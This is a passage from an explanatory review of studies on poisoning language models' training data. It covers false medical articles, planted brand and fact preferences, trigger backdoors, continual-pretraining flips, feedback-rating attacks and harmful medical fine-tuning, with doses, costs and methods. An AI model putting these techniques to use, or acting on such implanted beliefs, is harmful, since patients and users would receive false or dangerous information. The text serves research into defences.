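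Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate does not account for moderators or defences against automated posting, which would lower it. The estimate also applies to only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Advertising was not a workable way to insert text, because its content loads separately from the page. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages.

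Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 rewritten documents. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor in 6.7%. Rewriting removes meaningless strings but preserves the meaning of ordinary sentences, including false ones, so it protects well against many backdoors but much less against implanted facts.

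### False medical articles in The Pile

Alber and colleagues added false text directly to the training data of their own models, simulating an attacker who has already got past the filters. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers attacked some topics and kept others as controls.

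The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write the 50,000 false articles for less than $100. The articles averaged 600 tokens and resembled medical research, but gave advice that contradicts accepted practice.

They then trained a clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. Each training step used about a million tokens, of which an average of 5,242 (0.5%) or 10,484 (1%) came from the false articles. The token counts show that these percentages are shares of all training text, although TechSpot describes them as the share of relevant information that the researchers replaced. The difference matters because text about any one medical topic makes up only a small part of The Pile.

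At these rates a model must have trained on the same articles repeatedly. Fifty thousand articles of 600 tokens total 30 million tokens, while 0.5% of the training run is 157 million. A model that drew on all 50,000 would have trained on each one about five times at the 0.5% rate and about ten times at the 1% rate. This repetition probably helped the attack, since Chang and colleagues found that the effects of repeated exposures add up.

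To test for harmful output, Alber and colleagues gave the models ordinary openings such as "[topic] symptoms" or "[topic] treatment" and had them continue for at least 30 tokens. They varied the topic names with synonyms from a standard medical vocabulary. Separate experiments on vaccines used openings about safety, side effects and dangers. Reviewers read hundreds of the resulting passages from poisoned and clean models and judged whether they were harmful.

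TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more misinformation about the attacked topics and more harmful text about medical topics the researchers had not attacked. By the standards of knowledge editing, this is poor locality. Still, the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

These results show that training on false articles makes a model's medical text more harmful, but they are weaker evidence that the articles implanted particular facts. Reviewers scored passages for harm, and a passage can be harmful without repeating any claim from the false articles. The supplement also lists no matched control, such as a model trained on *accurate* articles written by GPT-3.5-turbo, so some of the harm could have come from training on a large amount of machine-written medical prose. That explanation is less plausible at the very low poisoning rates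 the study is known for, where such prose is a tiny part of the training data.

### What 0.001% and 4.8% mean

The best-known result comes from lowering the poison rate. Alber and colleagues trained larger models, with four billion weights, on about 100 billion tokens. They still found a statistically significant increase in harmful text when false articles supplied only 0.001% of the tokens. That rate is one token in 100,000:

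100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens

A million tokens is about 1,700 articles of 600 tokens each. The usual figure of 2,000 corresponds to articles of 500 tokens. At the price the researchers paid, 2,000 articles would cost less than $4. TechSpot quotes their projection that poisoning Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, at the same rate would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

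The 0.001% is a share of all training tokens. The size of the resulting harm is less clear. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions "increased by 4.8%". Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, gives a rise of about 5% with a P value of 0.03836, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if poisoning had no effect. Neither account states whether the increase is relative or absolute, and neither gives the clean model's rate.

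The reviewers read hundreds of passages, which suggests that the 4.8% rise is absolute, meaning 4.8 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the clean model's passages were harmful. An absolute rise would take the rate to 14.8%, and the reviewers would have had to read about 300 passages from each model to get a P value of 0.038 in a one-sided test. A relative rise would take the rate to only 10.48%, and they would have had to read about 25,000 passages from each model to get the same P value.

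TechSpot adds that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% rate. It does not identify the model behind this figure, and the study used more than one, so this figure and the 4.8 may come from different models. If they come from the same model, subtracting 4.8 would put the clean model's rate at a little over 2%.

If the result is in percentage points, it means about one extra harmful passage in every 21. That would be serious in a product that answers thousands of medical questions a day, but it is far from making a model reliably repeat a chosen falsehood. A P value of 0.038 is only modest evidence, particularly for the lowest of several rates tested, and Carew notes that the researchers used only one training dataset. The larger effects at higher rates make it more credible that the small one is real.

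### Wrong comparisons and favoured brands

Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to an implanted fact. Their belief-manipulation attack targeted 100 comparisons, of which half were between products and half had factual answers. For the factual comparisons, the false text always supported the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar, or that a hippopotamus weighs more than an elephant.

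GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison and gave every question two answers, one favouring each side. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the training data as short conversations with the attacker's preferred answer, and kept the other ten for testing. The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the other answer.

They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to seven billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. Post-training had two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the better one more probable. Neither stage contained false text.

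After both stages, the poisoned models still preferred the attacker's answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one model with seven billion parameters answered that Texas is slightly smaller and supported the claim with false areas for both states.

This experiment used a poison rate of 0.1%, the lowest at which Zhang and colleagues tested false comparisons. They tried lower rates only for their gibberish attack, in which a trigger makes the model produce random characters, because it was their most effective. That attack survived post-training at 0.001%, a figure that people sometimes wrongly apply to all of their attacks. The similar number in the medical study is a coincidence, and it comes from models that had not gone through post-training.

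The 0.1% also covered many claims at once. Zhang and colleagues list seven poisoning settings, which leave room for only one belief attack per model size, so each model apparently carried all 100 comparisons. The whole budget was 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison, which is roughly the amount of false text in the lowest-rate medical experiment. However, the conversations came from only 40 questions per comparison, so each question must have recurred hundreds of times, and developers often remove duplicates from web data.

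Graf and colleagues repeated the test with three of the brand comparisons: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained a separate set of models for each comparison, ranging from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and used three poison rates. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each comparison, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They used only SFT for post-training.

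The score is the share of tests in which the model found the attacker's answer more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three comparisons:

| Weights | Before SFT, 0.001% | Before SFT, 0.01% | Before SFT, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
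|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before SFT, the poison worked at every model size and poisoning rate tested. The model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the attacker's brand in 71.5% of tests at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, up from 52.5%. After SFT, this 19.0-point increase shrank to 2.6 points. At the same rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

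Even the remaining 2.6 points may be partly noise. Each of the three comparisons used 20 test questions, so 2.6 points is one or two questions out of 60. If the false text had caused the whole difference, more of it would probably have had a larger effect, but at this size the increases after SFT are 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points for rates that each differ by a factor of ten.

These conversations used the labels "User" and "Assistant", which real web comments would rarely contain. Graf and colleagues also tried question-and-answer labels and no labels at all. All three formats had similar effects before SFT. After SFT, the question-and-answer format still had an effect of 2.2 points in the model with 1.3 billion weights. At the same size, the model trained on unlabelled text, the format closest to an ordinary comment, ended 0.3 points below the clean model.

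### Whether post-training removes the effect

Zhang and colleagues conclude that manipulated beliefs persist through post-training, but Graf and colleagues found that little of the effect remains in their larger models. These conclusions are partly compatible, because Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. A reliable advantage of 2.6 points would meet that definition, though few users would notice it.

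The amount of false text does not explain the difference. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens favouring a single brand, roughly fifty times as many as Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison. Based on quantity alone, the brand preference should have been harder to remove.

Two studies differ on whether model size matters. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the effect, and if that trend continued, a model with seven billion weights would keep very little. Zhang and colleagues trained models up to that size and saw no clear relation between size and vulnerability to this attack. But they trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per weight for the smallest and 14 for the largest, while Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40. This difference in training relative to model size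 may explain why the results differ.

The two groups' measures are too similar to explain much of the difference between their results. Both groups compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, and neither based its main scores on answers the model wrote freely. Their results, like Meng and colleagues' editing scores, may therefore not match what a user would see.

The post-training recipes differ more. Zhang and colleagues used SFT on two older public collections of conversations, followed by DPO. Graf and colleagues used the chat and safety parts of Dolci, a newer collection, and trained on them twice. An extra stage would normally remove more of the effect, so the lack of DPO cannot explain why Graf and colleagues found a smaller effect. The newer examples may have taught the models to give more balanced answers about competing brands, or changed the weights more. Neither group tried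 the other's recipe on its own poisoned models, which would be the most direct test.

Another possible explanation is the format of the false text. Zhang and colleagues wrote it as conversations in the formats of five chat models, deliberately leaving out the format their own models would later use. A model that learns a false claim in several chat formats may be more likely to repeat it in a sixth. The results for unlabelled text are consistent with this, since the effect unrelated to chat disappeared most completely. If this explanation is right, ordinary web text would be less dangerous than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

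The subject could also matter. Half of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons were factual, while Graf and colleagues tested no factual comparisons. Post-training on chat gives a model many chances to become neutral about aircraft makers, but few to learn the height of Mont Blanc. However, Zhang and colleagues also found lasting effects for products, so the subject can explain only part of the difference.

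A third result, from Alber and colleagues, is difficult to compare with the others. They fine-tuned a model with four billion weights and a poison rate of 0.1% on 16,407 medical questions and answers, going through the set ten times. Harmful text did not become significantly less common, although training on correct medical information might be expected to work better than training on general chat. A non-significant result in a sample read by hand can still hide a moderate improvement, and the researchers call these tests rudimentary.

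The evidence suggests that post-training can considerably weaken a false claim that it never mentions, but developers cannot rely on it to do so. All of these models are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, and their post-training is much lighter.

### Share of the text or number of documents

Most of these experiments measure the attacker's effort as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on this share, larger training sets are safer, because an attacker has to supply more text to reach the same percentage. The projection of 40,000 articles for Llama 2 is based on this assumption. If success depends instead on the number of false documents, 2,000 articles would also be enough for two trillion tokens.

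Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the two possibilities for backdoors. They pretrained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more clean data from that of a larger model. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these effects, because they trained all their models on the same amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

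The researchers tested the gibberish backdoor and measured its effect by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 after the trigger a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They worked about equally well at every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

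A second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. It weakened slowly as the researchers continued training on clean text. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether other behaviours need more examples.

There is good reason to expect that false facts do. A trigger is a string that almost never appears in clean text, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicts the poisoned documents. But the maximum dose of acetaminophen appears on many accurate pages, and training on each of them pushes the model back towards 4,000 mg.

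The penalty used in training makes the difference precise, at least in a simplified case. Suppose that the same sentence appears M times with the false number and N times with the true one, and that the model gives the false number a probability p and the true one 1 − p. The total penalty is

−M log p − N log(1 − p)

It is lowest where −M/p + N/(1 − p) = 0, which gives

p = M / (M + N)

N is close to zero for a trigger, so p is close to 1 however much clean text the dataset contains, but N grows with the dataset for a fact. If a training set states the true dose 1,000 times and an attacker adds 250 false statements, p is 250/1,250, or 20%. In a set twenty times as large, with 20,000 true statements, the same 250 false statements make p 250/20,250, or 1.2%. The attacker would need 5,000 false statements to bring p back to 20%.

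Real models don't follow this calculation exactly. They treat sources differently, and may give one answer when the prompt reads like a medical article and another when it reads like a forum post. But the calculation suggests that a false fact's success depends mainly on its share of the text *on that subject*. If the subject is well covered, the attacker needs more documents as the dataset grows, as the older view holds, but if it is obscure, N stays small and a fixed number of documents may be enough.

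Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They do not make this comparison themselves, but each of their models read about 40 tokens per weight, so the number of poisoned tokens follows from the model's size and the poison rate. Here are two pairs of models that read similar amounts of false text at very different rates:

| Weights | All training tokens | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase before SFT |
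|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 |

In the first pair, a tenfold drop in the rate made no meaningful difference. In the second, the effect was less than a third smaller at the lower rate. At a constant rate of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, as the number of poisoned tokens rose twentyfold. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts these results better than the rate does, though part of the pattern may come from larger models learning more from each example.

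The check also concerns opinions about brands, which the web does not settle. Few pages state that Airbus makes better cargo planes than Boeing, so N is probably small, and the simplified calculation would predict a constant number here too. The result therefore does not show that 250 documents could change what a model says about a well-known medical fact.

It also doesn't show that 250 *comments* could change a preference. Graf and colleagues use Souly and colleagues' threshold to estimate that an attacker with a 0.13% chance of success per page would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. But Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a comment has about 50. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model equals about 10,000 comments, which at the same odds would require attempts on about eight million pages. That dose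 shifted the model's preference by 11 points, and most of the shift disappeared after SFT.

Medical subjects may be most at risk when the training data contains little accurate text about them to outweigh a falsehood. When Alber and colleagues counted their medical topics in The Pile, common terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest.

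## Experiments that poison later training and user feedback

Developers keep training models after pretraining, and each later round gives attackers another chance to implant a false fact. In *continual pretraining*, a developer resumes next-token training on newer text to keep the model current. In fine-tuning, a company or hospital trains a model on a smaller dataset, often its own records. Some providers also train on users' ratings of answers.

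Later training rounds use far less text than pretraining, so each false document makes up a larger share of the data. Two hundred false documents are 0.00002% of a pretraining set of a billion documents, but 10% of a set of 2,000.

Later training data may also contain few true statements that contradict the false ones, which makes N small in the simplified calculation p = M/(M + N). For example, a hospital's discharge notes might never mention the acetaminophen limit. If someone adds a false limit to those notes, only the model's earlier training counteracts it.

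Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical model, on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast cancer patients. They then trained it on sample answers that included a chosen word, such as an answer that named mesna instead of Tylenol (acetaminophen) for pain. The model went on to use the chosen words much more often. Counting words is a crude test, because an answer can mention a drug without recommending it.

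### Repeated falsehoods in continual pretraining

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether continual pretraining could make a model abandon facts that almost everyone knows. They paired true answers with false ones, such as puck with ball for what hockey players hit, Paris with Marseille for the capital of France, and cheetah with tiger for the fastest animal. GPT-5 proposed the false answers and a researcher checked them. The full dataset covers 212 subjects, but the training experiments used only 52 because of cost.

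The researchers turned each pair into short texts in the style of encyclopaedia entries, news reports, forum posts, social media captions and academic papers. They continued training four Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 500 million to seven billion weights, on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts gave the false answer. They counted a fact as "flipped" when the model gave the planted answer instead of the true one.

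The two versions of the paper report different flip rates:

| Share of texts that were false | Answers flipped, first version (October 2025) | Answers flipped, revision (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% | 8% (three-billion-weight model) |
| 50% | Over 60% for most models | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | 79–91% | Over 55% |

In the revision's abstract, Churina and colleagues report a flip rate above 55% at every share of false text from 50% to 100%, but their results section supports this only at 90% and 100%. Both versions show flips becoming more common as the share of false text rises. In the first version, larger models were not consistently more resistant, and the seven-billion-weight model had the highest flip rate when nearly all the text was false.

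These percentages are shares of a collection of texts written entirely about the 52 test facts, and this round of training used almost nothing else. At 50%, half of the texts about hockey pucks called them balls. At 100%, no text in the collection gave a true answer.

The 10% run of the three-billion-weight model and the lowest-rate experiment by Alber and colleagues, at 0.001% of all pretraining tokens, used similar amounts of false text. Their rates differ because the total amount of training text does. The 10% run lasted 11,310 steps of at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tokens each, or up to 11.6 million tokens in total. About 1.2 million of those were false, or roughly 22,000 per fact. Alber and colleagues spread about a million false tokens through 100 billion.

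The share of text *on the subject* is a better basis for comparison, and the simplified calculation uses it. That calculation predicts false answers 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the time at the four ratios. The 8% reported in the revision is close to the prediction for the lowest ratio, but at the 50% ratio the model gives the false answer much less often than predicted. One likely reason is that the model had already learned the right answers. Another is that some responses matched neither answer, including 28% of those in the 10% run.

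### Sudden flips and late layers

Churina and colleagues describe the flips as abrupt: a model gives the true answer at one saved checkpoint and the false one at the next. They measure the strength of a belief as

ΔLL = log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

A fact flips when ΔLL falls below zero. If the probabilities of the two answers move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the preferred answer changes although the model has hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that they could not save enough checkpoints to find exactly when a flip happened. A steady decline in ΔLL could therefore look like a sudden change of answer.

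The researchers used a method called the *logit lens* to see where in the model the false answer appears. It converts the vector at an intermediate layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. They then subtracted the score of the incorrect answer's first token from the score of the correct answer's first token. A difference of d means the correct token is eᵈ times as probable as the incorrect one.

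In the three-billion-weight model trained only on false texts, the average difference at the last of 36 layers was +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 after 11,610. A difference of −7.3 means the false token is about 1,500 times as probable as the true one. At the end of the 50% run the average was only −1.5, and in the 10% run it stayed positive. Most of the drop occurred in layers 25 to 36, while the averages in the middle layers stayed close to zero.

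Churina and colleagues interpret this as a failure to maintain a correct belief through the last layers, rather than the destruction of stored knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that any answer, true or false, becomes readable by the logit lens in late layers. In their 10% run, the preference for the *correct* answer also became strong in layers 30 to 36. The logit lens also only observes a model without changing it. When Meng and colleagues intervened in a different model by restoring its internal values, the middle layers mattered most for recalling a fact.

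The form of a question strongly affected the answer. In the hockey example, the model gave the false answer to a fill-in-the-blank question, a true-or-false question and a request for structured data when only 10% of the texts were false. It gave the false answer to a multiple-choice question only at 90%, and to a direct question and its paraphrase only at 100%. So at 10% the falsehood was not a belief in the sense used here, because the answer depended on how the question was asked. Switches to the false answer also carried over only imperfectly when the question was in another language.

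The researchers also showed models their own false answers and asked for the reasoning. Models at early checkpoints gave fluent explanations. One said that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons (it has two). The prompt had already supplied the false answer, so these replies may partly reflect a tendency to agree with the user. Later in training, the explanations became incoherent. One model, asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, wrote about planning a long weekend there, in the style of a travel forum. Another repeated "5 × 6 = 25" over and over. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would have to stop much earlier.

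### How a rating changes the weights

An attacker can use feedback to implant a false fact, even though users can only type prompts and give the model's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it produces the false one. If a provider trains on such ratings, the model can become more likely to produce the false statement, even when later users ask an ordinary question.

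The researchers trained mainly with *Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation* (KTO), which learns from single ratings, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers. For each rated response, the penalty is

1 − S(fβ(r − z)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r is log(P_new/P_old), where P_new is the response's probability under the model being trained and P_old is its probability under the original model. z is the average of r over the responses the model would now give, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. The constant β, 0.1 in these experiments, controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

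Before training, r and z are both zero, so the penalty is 0.5. After a thumbs-up, raising r lowers the penalty, so the algorithm shifts the weights to make the response more probable. A thumbs-down has the opposite effect. As in pretraining, the formula doesn't depend on whether the response is true.

The random choice matters because rewards have the most effect when the model gives the false response about half the time. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. Each reward then shifts the model's preference between the two answers in proportion to 1 − p, since an answer that is already certain cannot become more probable. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01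 when p is 0.01. Real models came close enough to an even split. A Qwen model produced the false statement in about 47% of attempts, and Zephyr-7B, the main model in the study, did so in 68%.

### False headlines from user ratings

Hilel and colleagues first tried to train Zephyr-7B to treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real. They used 2,000 rated responses, 10% from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Before training, the model preferred the false claim in 5% of two-option questions. The attack raised this to 51% with the random-choice prompt alone, and to 65% when the prompt also included the question "What is a Wag?" It reached 97% when the attacker could write the responses as well as rate them.

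They then used false financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index or Apple cancelling production of the iPhone 17. Training on the same mixture of 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model preferred the false headline from 34% to 80.7%. The starting figure is high because this small model was already unreliable on such questions. News also differs from settled knowledge like the height of Everest, because a model's training data doesn't cover events after it ends.

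Hilel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 1,000 poisoned examples among 2,000 ordinary ratings, the model preferred false headlines 85% of the time, up from 26.75% without poison. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, it preferred them 73% of the time, up from 32%. The increase was nearly a third smaller with five times as much ordinary data, so the share of poisoned examples still mattered somewhat. In the revised paper, the researchers say the 73% result held at a dilution of one to 100, but their earlier version gives that figure for 1,000 poisoned examples, a ratio of one to ten.

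The ordinary ratings also did unusually little to counteract the planted headlines. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, and the researchers chose the dataset partly because it should barely change the model. They describe the ordinary ratings as unrelated to the planted headlines. In the simplified calculation, N was therefore close to zero, so the number of false examples should matter more than their share. Souly and colleagues also experimented with fine-tuning, but they tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer harmful questions, so their results don't settle whether number matters more than share for false facts.

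All of these scores come from comparing the probabilities of two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the attack on facts mostly failed. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. By contrast, an attack that trained the model to write insecure code worked in 60% of open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. The model already knew how to write such code, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

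The effect also depended on the training method. When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, they reported an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but KTO reached 65% in the matching experiment.

For this attack to work on a commercial provider, the provider would have to train on ratings from ordinary users and keep each response together with the prompt that produced it. Its filters would have to let through prompts that dictate the possible answers, and hundreds of similar ratings from one account or a group of accounts. The update would also have to follow the ratings closely enough for a small group to influence it. Hilel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that learning from user feedback had unexpectedly made a model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. The disclosure is evidence that user ratings can reach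 a major provider's training, but not that all the other conditions hold. The researchers tested only open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

### Harmful advice from medical fine-tuning

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning run and distributes the resulting model to others. They used GPT-4 to summarise 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records, with 1,000 notes for training and 200 for testing.

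For each patient, the researchers prepared a normal response and a harmful one for each of three tasks. For prevention, the harmful response cited the patient's condition as a reason not to get a COVID-19 vaccine. For treatment, it added ibuprofen and warfarin, which together can cause dangerous bleeding. For diagnosis, it recommended unnecessary scans, including ultrasound, X-ray, CT and MRI.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, and several open models on Google and Amazon cloud servers. They also trained matched controls on the normal responses. Here are some of the results, as the share of the test patients for whom each model gave the recommendation:

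| Model | Vaccine, control → poisoned | Dangerous drug combination, control → poisoned | MRI scan, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100.0% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |

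Some of these effects are easy to misjudge without the controls. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8.0% of patients before any fine-tuning and to 86.6% after training on normal responses, while the poisoned model recommended it to 2.5%. The content of the training answers therefore mattered much more than a comparison with the original model alone would suggest.

The models gave harmful advice about patients who were not in the training data, and the pattern was similar for patients from a separate collection of published case reports, so the models had learned a general tendency rather than a list of answers. Llama-2 7B and 70B responded similarly to increasing amounts of poison, and the newer Llama-3.3 70B was more vulnerable than either.

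Yang and colleagues do not say what share of the training data was poisoned for the results in their main table. It was probably 100%, since they describe the models in a related benchmark test as trained only on poisoned data. Harmful advice became more common as they raised the share. For CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off at around 75%, while for vaccines and ultrasound it kept growing. They conclude that such an attack needs a substantial proportion of poisoned examples.

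This experiment measured advice, which is not quite the same as an implanted fact. A model that adds ibuprofen and warfarin to every prescription might still answer correctly if asked whether the two drugs are safe together. The vaccine responses are closer to a false belief because each gives a medical reason why the vaccine would be unsafe for that patient.

### Which doses are realistic

The three designs assume very different attackers, so their success rates do not rank the dangers of later training:

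| Study | Access needed | Dose | Model size | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | A way to get text into a model update | 10–100% of the texts about 52 facts | 0.5 to 7 billion weights | Whether the model gives the planted answer |
| Hilel and colleagues | An ordinary user account | 200 of 2,000 rated responses in the main tests, up to 5,000 of 10,000 | 7 billion weights | Which of two statements is more probable, and answers to open questions |
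| Yang and colleagues | Control of the fine-tuning run | Up to 100% of 1,000 training notes | 7 to 70 billion weights, plus GPT models of undisclosed size | Advice about 200 patients |

The high share of harmful examples in the medical study is realistic for the attacker it describes, who runs the fine-tuning. That attacker can make every example harmful and can use a language model to produce a thousand of them cheaply. The difficulty is persuading a hospital to use the resulting model. The same share is unrealistic for someone who contributes a few records to a hospital's own training set, and the effect would be weaker at the lower shares that person could reach.

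In continual pretraining, an attacker could plausibly write 10% of the new text on a little-known subject. Writing half of it would be feasible mainly for subjects that almost nobody else writes about, such as a newly launched product, and impossible for a widely covered fact such as the capital of France. A real update would also mix the false text with much unrelated material, and Chang and colleagues found that models gradually lose newly learned facts as they train on other text. The flip rates in *Layer of Truth* therefore probably overstate the effect that the same share of false text would have in practice.

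One determined person could submit 200 feedback ratings, but an attacker could realistically supply 10% of all ratings only at a small company that collects few of them. If a provider trained on a million ratings, 200 would be 0.02% of them, and 10% would be 100,000. The lowest share of poisoned data for which Hilel and colleagues clearly report a result is one poisoned example for every ten ordinary ones, and they measured that result with two-option questions. They had to poison half of the training set to change even 16% of answers to open-ended questions.

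## Experiments on how firmly a false fact is held

In most experiments so far, researchers asked an attacked model for the altered fact, sometimes in different words, and counted the false answers. A model can give those answers by repeating a sentence it has learned, even if it does not use the false fact in its reasoning or defend it when a user objects.

Two studies tested whether models do more than repeat an implanted false fact, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, models held to the false facts when argued with, while in the other they favoured the false facts almost every time but seldom acted on them.

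### Training on documents from an invented world

Slocum and colleagues studied *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), which trains a finished model on thousands of machine-written documents that all take a false claim for granted. Researchers developed the method for safety research, not for attacks, and use it to give a model a false belief about its situation and see how it behaves, to test whether auditors can find something planted in a model, and to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger built a variant that they describe as a research tool, not a technique for deployed models.

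The procedure starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, which makes about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per claim, or about twenty times what Zhang and colleagues used for each of their comparisons. The false claim typically began to appear in the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

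The researchers implanted 24 false claims, which they sorted by how much existing knowledge each one contradicts:

| Category | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
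| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

### Three measures of depth

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They measure it in three ways.

*Generality* is whether the model uses the false fact in related tasks. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, which depends directly on the temperature. They also asked it about safety rules in commercial kitchens and had it roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on the temperature only through wear on the ovens.

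*Robustness* is whether the model keeps to the false fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. They also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

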